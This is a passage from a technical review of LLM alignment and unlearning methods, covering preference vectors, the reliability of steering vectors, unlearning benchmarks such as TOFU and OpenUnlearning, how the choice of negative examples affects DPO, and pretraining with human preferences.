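Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared adding the difference between two models' weights with adding only the changes from training on good examples. They used pairs of answers that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each quality, they trained one model with DPO on the original labels and another with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the worse answer. The difference between the two models' weights is a *preference vector*. For the "both sides" results in the table, they added the vectors for both qualities to the original weights. For "good side only", they added just the changes from the two models trained on the original labels.

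| Model | Helpfulness, good side only | Helpfulness, both sides | Harmlessness, good side only | Harmlessness, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The scores come from models trained to predict human judgments, and higher is better. Using good and bad examples together scored higher in every comparison, and the harmlessness scores roughly doubled or more.

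Part of the gain may come simply from using a larger update. The good-side and bad-side updates pointed in broadly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71 (−1 would be exactly opposite). If the two updates are equally long, their difference is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as each. Liang and colleagues set the scaling coefficients of the full vectors to 1 after finding that scores peaked near there. A fairer test would also find the best scale for the good-side update when it is used alone.

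Judging from the same cosines, and again assuming equal lengths, roughly 14% to 27% of each update's squared length is common to both sides and cancels in the subtraction. The share may be this small because each side already comes from DPO, whose loss compares two answers to the same prompt. Two supervised fine-tunes, one on good text and one on bad, would probably have more in common. Because both sides use DPO, "good side only" doesn't test training without bad examples. The comparison also doesn't include subtracting the bad side alone.

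Subtraction can also magnify noise. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds, which change random choices such as the order of the data. With DPO, the vectors were almost identical across seeds. With PPO, the reinforcement learning method from the earlier sections, the good-side updates for helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 across seeds and the bad-side updates 0.87, but the vectors produced by subtracting one side from the other averaged only 0.26. Most of what stayed the same across seeds must have been common to both sides, so subtraction removed it and left a vector that depended heavily on the seed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is PPO's sensitivity to noise in the reward.

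### How often steering goes the wrong way

Steering with the average difference between good and bad examples may not work on every new prompt. Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets, mostly of model-written questions about personality and attitudes to AI risk. For each test question, they varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the good answer minus that of the bad one. If steering works, this gap grows with λ. For every behaviour, the gap shrank on some questions as λ increased, and in several datasets it shrank on nearly half of them.

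Some of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had assigned these at random, so "A" was the good answer as often as "B" and their effects on the vector should have cancelled. The vector still often worked better when the good answer had a particular letter. It was easier to steer towards "B" in a dataset on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and towards "A" in one on self-awareness. Balancing the data can remove a feature from the average without making the model respond evenly to the vector.

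*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same Llama 2 chat model as Tan and colleagues and found that steering moved about a third of samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. Collecting more examples of the same kind is unlikely to fix this, because drawing a new set of 200 to 500 samples gave almost the same vector (cosine similarity above 0.99).

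Braun and colleagues compared steering vectors from seven prompt formats, some with the answer in the prompt and some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors from the same questions in different formats could differ greatly, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format clearly outperformed the others. So there may be no single direction for a behaviour that every set of good and bad examples recovers.

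Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the good and bad activations formed separate groups along the steering vector. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to using a straight line to approximate behaviours that the model often represents in a more complicated way.

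Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea on six newer models and 38 datasets, including seven on safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖v‖² / (total variance of good activations + total variance of bad activations)

If the two means are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2, or 2. If each variance is 10, the ratio falls to 0.2 because the groups overlap much more. Across all models and datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers. The agreement between individual pairs, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, correlated almost as strongly.

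They also built artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, which suggests that a low ratio indicates a badly estimated vector. For real models, the evidence is only a correlation, and it comes from multiple-choice answers. A developer can compute the ratio before steering, but needs activations from both good and bad examples to do so.

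### Is steering towards something the reverse of steering away?

Flipping the sign of a difference vector should turn "more like this" into "less like this". In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested how well this works in each direction for the language a model writes in. He ran principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on the activations from thousands of translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. He then steered with it at many layers and strengths, counting an output as a success if it was mostly in the target language and not too repetitive.

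Steering Qwen 3.5 9B from Chinese to English succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. English was the easier target in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included it, although the gap was as small as 34.5% against 20.9% in Gemma 4 12B. The result doesn't depend on using principal component analysis, since CAA also succeeded more often towards English (25% of cases) than away from it (11%) in a smaller Qwen model.

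These shares measure how wide the range of workable settings is. With the right layer and strength, all four models between 8 and 12 billion parameters could switch completely in either direction. Neither direction had the same consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish, so the asymmetry seems to come from English's special place in these models.

The language tests don't compare good examples with bad ones. Every step towards English along this direction is also a step away from Chinese. Srivastav's ablation test is closer to a negative-only instruction, because it removed the language component without adding anything in its place. In answers that would have been Chinese, removing the component at the final layer of the smaller Qwen model cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English. Removing it at early and middle layers had little effect.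 The switch to English resembles the earlier result for token probabilities, in which suppressing one output shifts probability to whatever was already likely.

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two halves of a difference more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which people can label. They subtracted the average features of undesired texts from those of desired ones, which gave them one list of features to strengthen and another to suppress. They dropped the second list because including it often made steering worse and gave inconsistent results.

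Their explanation is that wanted examples resemble each other more than unwanted ones do. For a vector meant to produce praise, most of the features to strengthen concerned encouragement, admiration or good wishes. The features to suppress ranged from crime and sarcasm to fatigue and possessive pronouns. Suppressing so many kinds of language can damage ordinary text. The features to suppress also depended heavily on which unwanted texts they chose. For a vector about conspiracy theories, these texts included remarks about a weather forecast and a phone battery, and weather descriptions appeared among the features to suppress.

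Although Soo and colleagues dropped those features, they still used the bad examples. Subtracting these examples at the start helped determine which features to strengthen. In this method, bad examples worked better as a baseline for comparison than as a list of things to avoid.

It is uncertain whether the same holds for safety, because neither Soo and colleagues nor Srivastav tested refusals of harmful requests. Soo and colleagues tested nine topics and moods, such as weddings, London and anger, by having two Gemma 2 models continue the words "I think". If their explanation is right, strengthening the features of refusal should work better than suppressing those of harm, because refusals tend to resemble each other while harmful answers vary. A chat model that already tends to refuse might also fall back on refusing, as models fall back on English in the language tests, while a model without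 safety training might fall back on complying.

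## How much do the choice of examples and the strength of training matter?

The choice of examples and the strength of training can both matter as much as the training objective. Changing the training pairs, the weight of the retain loss or the stopping point can reverse which of two objectives performs better, and published comparisons often change several of these at once.

### What differs besides the loss

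Different unlearning methods need different data, so comparing two methods often means comparing two datasets too. *CALIBURN* (2026) compares a method that needs no retain set with seven others. Of these, RMU requires a retain set, and FLAT requires contrasting examples alongside the forget set. If FLAT beats gradient ascent (GA), the reason may be its loss function or the extra examples, which GA did not receive.

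Methods also differ in how strongly they suppress the bad output. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark of eight unlearning methods, tested whether an outsider could still tell that the forget set had been in the training data. Most methods suppressed the forget set too little or too much. Without a retain loss, GA and negative preference optimization (NPO) suppressed it too much, and the models lost much of their general usefulness. With a KL retain loss, both methods tended to suppress it too little. The retain loss therefore weakened the suppression as well as protecting other abilities.

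Before crediting a result to the objective, a researcher has to match at least four things:

- how far each model suppresses the bad output;
- which parameters training can change, since a small adapter may limit the damage from any loss;
- whether the examples are on-policy;
- which extra losses are present, and how much weight they have.

The amount of supervised fine-tuning done beforehand can matter too. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares paired losses with pointwise losses, which score each answer separately, after the same supervised fine-tuning. Paired losses generally did better when more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was used. At 3%, a pointwise loss called ASFT beat some paired losses, but not direct preference optimization (DPO).

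### Comparing models at equal retention

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, corrected for unequal doses after training. They mixed the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

For each method, the researchers chose the largest α at which the model kept a fixed share of its original score on the retained material. They then compared how much of the forget set each model still remembered.

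The measure was *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that a model can complete exactly when given the beginning. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, the score is 0.75. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores on the forget set for Llama 2 7B after mixing, when the task was to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

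| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GA alone | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GA with prediction loss on the retain set | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| GA with KL retain loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

GA with a well-tuned retain loss was competitive with NPO and often better, despite its poor reputation. But on the smaller Phi-1.5 model, NPO was the best of these methods at forgetting 1%. In one case at 5%, stopping early made more difference than switching loss. It cut the score of GA with the KL loss from 0.10 to 0.02 and improved retention, while the gap between that method and NPO was less than 0.02.

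The match was only approximate, with retention scores for the methods in the table ranging from 0.70 to 0.78. Wang and colleagues also tuned λ separately for each loss, using 2 for the prediction loss, 10 for the KL loss and 20 for NPO. The results therefore compare losses combined with different degrees of protection, rather than the losses alone.

### Some bad examples are worth keeping

Even with one loss, the choice of bad examples can decide whether training helps. Feng and colleagues drew 150 random groups of 32 bad answers from each of three datasets and measured how unlearning each group changed a Llama 2 model's alignment. Some groups improved it and others made it worse. For GA with a penalty on weight changes, they estimate the effect of unlearning one answer with weight ω as

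change in average reward ≈ −(ω/2) × (gradient of the reward · gradient of the bad answer's log-probability)

Unlearning an answer helps when the weight changes that make it less likely also raise the average reward. Unlearning a bad answer may not raise the average reward, because the same weights also support good answers.

Wrong answers can also contain correct steps that a penalty discourages, as the earlier GRPO experiments showed, and a model can learn a lot from those steps. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 41.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 52.8% after training on correct solutions to the same problems. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10.0%.

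### Near-misses as teaching material

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that the most useful wrong answers were *near-misses*, which are plausible but incorrect. They trained two adapters, small sets of added weights, on the same base model. One learned to produce correct answers and the other to produce incorrect ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, their system, Likra, picks the option with the highest value of

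log-probability under the correct-answer model − log-probability under the wrong-answer model

On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Mistral 7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after training on correct answers only and 81.2% with Likra. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers usually added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that in this range, one wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as one correct answer.

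They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. Near-misses were wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" Irrelevant answers were wrong options for other ARC questions, and unrelated answers came from another benchmark. Near-misses helped most. Writing style alone is unlikely to explain this, because the irrelevant answers were also wrong options from ARC.

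But Likra still reached about 70% when its second model was trained on unrelated text, outperforming the model trained only on correct answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from the subtraction itself, which can cancel a model's preference for common wording regardless of what the second model learned. The ten-to-one figure applies to this two-model system and does not measure how much a wrong answer helps in DPO or NPO.

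### Do near-misses contradict the displacement results?

Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar answers were the ones most likely to make the good answer less likely under DPO. That seems to conflict with the advice to use near-misses, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hamdan and Yuret | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose among listed answers | Write an answer, such as a refusal |
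| Training on the bad answer | Makes it more likely, in a separate adapter | Makes it less likely relative to the good answer, in the same model |
| Meaning of "close" | A wrong option for the same question | Similar hidden states, as measured by the CHES score |
| Measure of success | The correct option scores highest | The good answer's probability and the rate of refusal |

The findings are compatible. Likra never lowers an answer's probability during training, so its wrong examples cannot make similar correct ones less likely in the other adapter. A multiple-choice test would also miss most displacement. If the correct option becomes a hundred times less likely and the wrong options a thousand times less likely, the model still picks the correct one. In free writing, the lost probability might go to something worse than any of the options.

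A wrong answer can also be close to the correct one in one of these ways but not the other. "Salt water" is a plausible wrong answer to a reader when the correct answer is "table salt", but that doesn't show how similar their hidden states are. Deng and colleagues describe a case where both kinds of closeness are present. Two search-agent runs differed only at the end, where one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland". GRPO rewarded the first and penalised the second, although their tokens were almost all the same.

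### The same close pairs under different losses

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested training on pairs of good and bad open-ended answers that differ only slightly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer with as few changes as possible. The original became the bad answer and the revision the good one. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote new answers from scratch, which gave pairs from the same two models but with less overlap. Two further datasets used a judge to choose between existing answers, either from Llama itself or from other models.

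They compared DPO with two losses of their own. With r = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), these are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

APO-zero raises the probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the bad answer's more. The table shows the largest percentage-point gain over the original model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

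| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| New answers by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |

Under all three losses, close pairs worked better than looser pairs by the same authors. DPO gained little from them, while APO-zero gained the most of any combination. The gradients of these two losses point in the same direction at the first step. They diverge later because APO-zero's push on each answer weakens as that answer's r moves away from zero, while DPO's pushes on the two answers stay equal. If r⁻ has fallen to −3 and r⁺ is still zero, APO-zero's upward push is more than five times as strong as its downward one.

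APO-down does better in the last row because models weaker than Llama wrote about 80% of the good answers. Making these answers more likely can teach a model to write worse ones. A pair shows only which of its two answers is better, not whether either is better than what the model already writes.

These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints. On a later set of questions, APO-zero's lead over DPO on the minimal revisions shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

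### How large should the gap in quality be?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on mathematics and varied the gap in ability between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected solutions, while the models that wrote the chosen ones ranged up to 49 billion parameters. Results on mathematics barely changed as the gap grew, but results on science and programming, which were absent from training, improved steadily.

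Because the rejected answers stayed fixed, a wider gap also meant better preferred answers, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Another test by Lee and colleagues supports the gap as the explanation. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse, but training it to prefer those solutions to the 3-billion-parameter model's improved it about as much as training on verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

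Whether the final answer was correct mattered surprisingly little. When one model wrote both solutions in each pair, preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the mathematics score from 71.1% to 73.0%, and the least effective combination still raised it to 71.9%. Even preferring an incorrect solution to a correct one helped. Lee and colleagues infer that models trained with DPO learn mainly from the quality of the reasoning. But correct solutions probably also tend to have better reasoning, so the gain from reversed pairs suggests that some of the improvement doesn't depend on which solution is better.

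Choosing pairs with large differences in quality can also reduce the amount of data needed. The 5,000 pairs with the largest differences gave results comparable to the full 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write well-formatted, convincing solutions with wrong results. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO on three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models' averages over seven benchmarks rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, although the abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%. Using ordinary wrong answers instead lowered the averages by 0.5 to 3.9 points. In these tests, the convincing wrong answers avoided that loss but added little to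 the earlier training.

DPO can still do harm if the rejected solutions aren't required to be wrong. When Di and colleagues dropped that requirement for the generator's solutions and applied DPO to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3% to 27.0%. Lee and colleagues saw no such damage from pairs in which both solutions were correct. This may be because both of their solutions came from the same model, while Di and colleagues paired a model's own solutions with those of a separate generator, which the model could learn to avoid by recognising their style.

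### What DPO learns from the answers it samples

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed how the answers in the training data affect DPO. In their theory, a small training step makes an answer more likely if it wins more comparisons than the current model predicts. An answer that wins 70% of the time therefore becomes less likely if the model predicted 90%. The change is larger when the answer appears often in the data. Answers that never appear get no direct signal, however good or harmful they are.

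If a good answer appears in only one pair, its recorded win rate is 100%, which is always above the model's prediction, so in theory its probability must rise. In a test with one pair, it did rise, and so did the probability of an answer similar in meaning, noticeably. The bad answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. But when Kim and colleagues took one training step on a whole dataset, many good answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to *spillover*, in which an update for one answer also moves similar ones. The theory leaves out spillover because it assumes that answers do not share weights.

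They also improved the good answers in UltraFeedback by sampling from the starting model and keeping the answer that a reward model scored highest. DPO on the improved data beat DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, with new samples from the improved model, the figure was 58.6%. The quality of the good answers, the length of training and the use of on-policy samples all changed together, so it's unclear from the win rate which one mattered.

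### A matched comparison

A fair test could start from one open model that still answers many harmful requests. The researcher samples a harmful answer to each request, writes a refusal to go with it, and trains copies of the model in four ways:

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals | Compares the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Yes | No | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
| NPO plus supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
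| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combined run is the important control because it trains on the same text as DPO but treats the two answers separately. A difference between the two runs therefore reflects how the loss uses the answers, not whether refusals were available. GA or unlikelihood training could replace NPO. Repeating the experiment with harmful answers from another model would test the effect of off-policy data.

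Every run should update the same parameters with the same optimiser, batch size, retain set and type of retain loss. The researcher should tune λ, the weight on the retain loss, separately for each objective, because the losses have gradients of different sizes and the same λ can protect one model more than another. Each objective should get the same number of tuning runs, covering several values of λ, including zero.

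Each objective also needs testing at several training strengths. The researcher can vary the learning rate and β, save checkpoints throughout training, and measure how often each checkpoint gives a harmful answer to reworded versions of the training requests. The log-probability of the harmful answer is a poor substitute for this rate, because GA can keep lowering it long after the answer has stopped appearing in samples.

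The results then go on a graph, with the harmful-answer rate on one axis and an outcome, such as general capability, on the other. Suppose GA ends at a harmful-answer rate of 2% and has lost 6 points on a general test, while DPO ends at 20% and has lost 2 points. If GA had lost only 1 point when it passed 20%, it did less damage than DPO at the same harmful-answer rate, even though its final loss was larger. Curves can be compared only where their harmful-answer rates overlap, and the graph should mark any model that produces gibberish as broken. Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints on separate questions and repeat each run with several random seeds.

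## Which objective costs the most general capability?

Of the three main objectives that act on output probabilities, gradient ascent (GA) usually reduces general capability the most. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduce it much less, and by similar amounts when used with a tuned retain loss. A negative-only objective such as NPO tends to produce broken text when pushed too far, while a paired objective such as DPO, if its good answer is a refusal, can produce a fluent model that responds "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

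### Four kinds of damage

| Damage | What a user sees | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Wrong answers on subjects nobody wanted to remove | Accuracy, or the probability of the right answer |
| Incoherent text | Repeated words, stray symbols, gibberish | Perplexity, or a classifier for gibberish |
| Reduced diversity | The same few words or solutions every time | Entropy, or Pass@k at high k |
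| Feigned ignorance | "I don't know" or a refusal in reply to a harmless question | Written answers to ordinary questions |

A multiple-choice test can miss the last three. It measures only which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that would write gibberish or "I don't know" in free-form answers may still get full marks. Diversity can also fall while accuracy rises, as happened in the mathematics experiments when training used only correct answers.

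### Two hundred invented authors

Much of the evidence comes from the TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) benchmark. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance, because GPT-4 had otherwise given most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers".

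A model first learns about all 200 authors through fine-tuning, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). The authors are invented, so the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. A second model, fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept, shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

TOFU has two main scores, and both use the *truth ratio*. For each question, this compares five wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

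R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

The wrong answers keep the right answer's wording but change the fact, for example from "Historical Fiction" to "Romance". A model that knows the fact has a low R.

*Model utility* measures general capability. It combines the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's written answer and the reference answer (ROUGE), and 1 − R, with a floor of zero. The benchmark computes all three on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts, then takes the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. One low number reduces the harmonic mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. If eight numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45.

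*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the model never trained on the forgotten authors. It applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the two models' values of R on the forgotten questions. The score is the test's p-value, and researchers count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model fails if it has forgotten too much or too little. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. The 1% level has 40 and the 10% level has 400, so the same difference between the models is easier to detect with 400.

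### How the methods did in 2024

Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Three used GA, either alone, with a prediction loss on the retain set, or with a KL retain loss. The fourth, which they called "preference optimization", was ordinary supervised training on answers such as "I do not know the answer", plus a retain loss. They had also tried the original DPO loss but found it unstable.

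All four methods severely reduced utility when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. Some models wrote gibberish after only two epochs, even with a retain loss. When asked about one author's future plans, a Llama model trained with GA and the KL loss began a sentence about a successful series and ended it with "running running running".

Knowledge close to the forget set degraded first. With gradient ascent (GA) and a retain loss at the 5% forget level, ROUGE fell sharply on the retained authors, fell less on real authors, and hardly changed on general facts. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of this damage.

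Zhang and colleagues then tested NPO and the actual DPO loss on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with "I don't know" as DPO's good answer. When the model had to forget 5% of the data, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. GA's forget quality peaked early and then collapsed, after six gradient steps when the model had to forget 1% of the data.

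DPO and supervised "I don't know" training had a different problem. The models also gave that reply to common-sense questions. *MEOW* (2024) describes this problem in versions of DPO with a retain loss and points out that it lowers both scores. Utility falls because the model declines questions it could answer, and forget quality falls because a model that had never been trained on the authors would not reply that way. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss instead gave fluent, wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers elsewhere.

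TOFU counts a fluent wrong answer as success because it aims to imitate a model that never saw the data. For harmful requests, a developer may well prefer the refusal, so DPO's replies on the forget set would be fine. Only their spread to harmless questions would count as damage.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO reduced model utility by 17% on average across the three task sizes, measured at the epoch with the best forget quality.

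### Why a retain loss can improve forgetting

A larger weight on the retain loss can protect general ability without weakening forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 5 in the 10% task, utility rose throughout. Forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, but it had fallen by the time the weight reached 5.

They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. An invented example shows why the score would then improve. Suppose a model that never saw an author gives the right answer an average probability of 0.20 per token and the wrong ones 0.18, so R, the ratio of wrong to right, is 0.9. Fine-tuning on the author might change these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.15, which makes R 0.25. NPO alone might then lower them to 0.001 and 0.01, which makes R 10, much further from the target of 0.9 than the fine-tuned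 model was. Most tokens in these answers belong to a pattern like "her primary genre is", which also appears in answers about the retained authors. A retain loss keeps that pattern likely, so only the genre loses probability and R can settle near 0.9.

If the retain loss has too much weight, the push to forget becomes too weak, as MUSE found for the KL version. The best weight depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 to forget half of the authors and 12 to forget 90% of them. In both cases, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55.

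### After more equal tuning

The 2024 comparisons tuned some methods more than others. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning runs on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. All eight methods included a retain term. The paper's utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish on the forgotten questions, and the starting model scores 1. A higher forgetting score means less of the knowledge remains.

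| Method | Examples in the forget loss | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never trained on the forget set | None | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | Bad only | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| NPO | Bad only | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | Good and bad | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | Good and bad | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Supervised "I don't know" | Good only | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| GA | Bad only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| UNDIAL | Bad only | 0.27 | 0.78 |
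| RMU | Bad only | 0.47 | 0.61 |

AltPO is a form of DPO whose good answers are plausible alternative facts that the model itself writes. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions with the bad token's logit lowered.

NPO and DPO forgot similar amounts here, so their utility can be compared fairly directly. It differs by 0.04, which is small for a result from one model and one benchmark. The DPO model must have replied "I don't know" to questions it could answer much less often than in 2024, since frequent replies of that kind would have pulled its utility well below 0.95. Better tuning of the retain loss is a likely reason. Replacing "I don't know" with alternative facts did not change utility.

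GA lost about a fifth of its utility, but it also forgot far more than the others, with a forgetting score three times that of the model that never saw the data. The tuning procedure encouraged this, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings based on a combination of forgetting and utility, which rewards excessive forgetting. A gentler run of GA might have kept more utility. This fits the results at equal retention in the previous section, where GA with a well-tuned retain loss could compete with NPO.

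RMU has the lowest utility. The gibberish check may partly explain this, because RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, which could easily turn answers to forgotten questions into gibberish.

The overall ranking depends heavily on whether it includes privacy, which Dorna and colleagues measured by testing how closely each model resembled one that had never seen the forget set. SimNPO came first and GA last when privacy was included, but GA came first and SimNPO sixth when it was left out. The utility column is therefore a better guide to lost capability than the overall ranking.

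*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the original benchmark, TOFU, with the same two models as the 2024 paper. It reports higher forget quality than competing methods and much less overlap with the forgotten answers. Thorough forgetting still makes models less useful, as the drop in usefulness under Yin and colleagues' added loss showed.

### Learning from bad text during pretraining

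All of these methods repair a finished model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used judgments of good and bad text from the start of training. They trained models (124 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens) to avoid producing toxic text, personal data or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code.

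"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trains the model to predict all of the text. At run time, the developer supplies the "good" marker. Filtering discards the worst documents. Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary objective on good sentences and lowers the probability of tokens in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) give more weight to text with better scores.

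Conditional training teaches a model the difference between good and bad text without training it to make any text less likely. It is not strictly a paired objective, because it never compares two answers to the same prompt. It gave the best overall trade-off, and average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

To measure capability, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average scores were:

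| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Unlikelihood training lowered general capability by 3.3 points in the toxicity models but didn't lower it in the personal-data models. This may be because it suppressed the unwanted behaviour by different amounts, greatly reducing toxicity but only slightly reducing leaks of personal data. The code models fit this explanation less well, since unlikelihood training changed their behaviour only slightly but gave them the lowest scores of any objective on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs.

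The same split appeared when another language model wrote prompts over ten rounds to provoke bad output. Unlikelihood training was the most robust objective against toxicity, by a wide margin, and the least robust against leaks of personal data. The most effective prompt produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model, 0.16 in the conditional one and 0.008 in the unlikelihood one. The unlikelihood model may have resisted toxic prompts partly because training damaged its ability to continue any text, since it also did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage.

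The objectives also differed in the kind of damage they did. Unlikelihood training kept the overall variety of words but slightly increased repetition within a text. Conditional training and, to a lesser degree, filtering reduced the variety of words without adding much repetition. None of these effects was severe.

Korbak and colleagues note that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by adding such markers to only a fraction of the pretraining text. This result supports conditional training at a much larger scale, but the evidence against unlikelihood in pretraining still comes from very small models.

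### What steering costs

A steering vector can make a model worse while it is on, but it doesn't change the weights, so a developer can undo any damage by switching it off. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (February 2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau predicted how the damage grows with the steering strength α when the vector is a difference of means.

They analysed a simplified model that has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the good contexts minus its average log-probability after the bad ones. Steering raises the token's logit by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and so has no effect. Each probability p(z) is therefore multiplied by exp(αM(z)) and rescaled, and the average prediction loss in that context rises by

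log(average of exp(αM)) − α × (average of M) ≈ (α²/2) × variance of M

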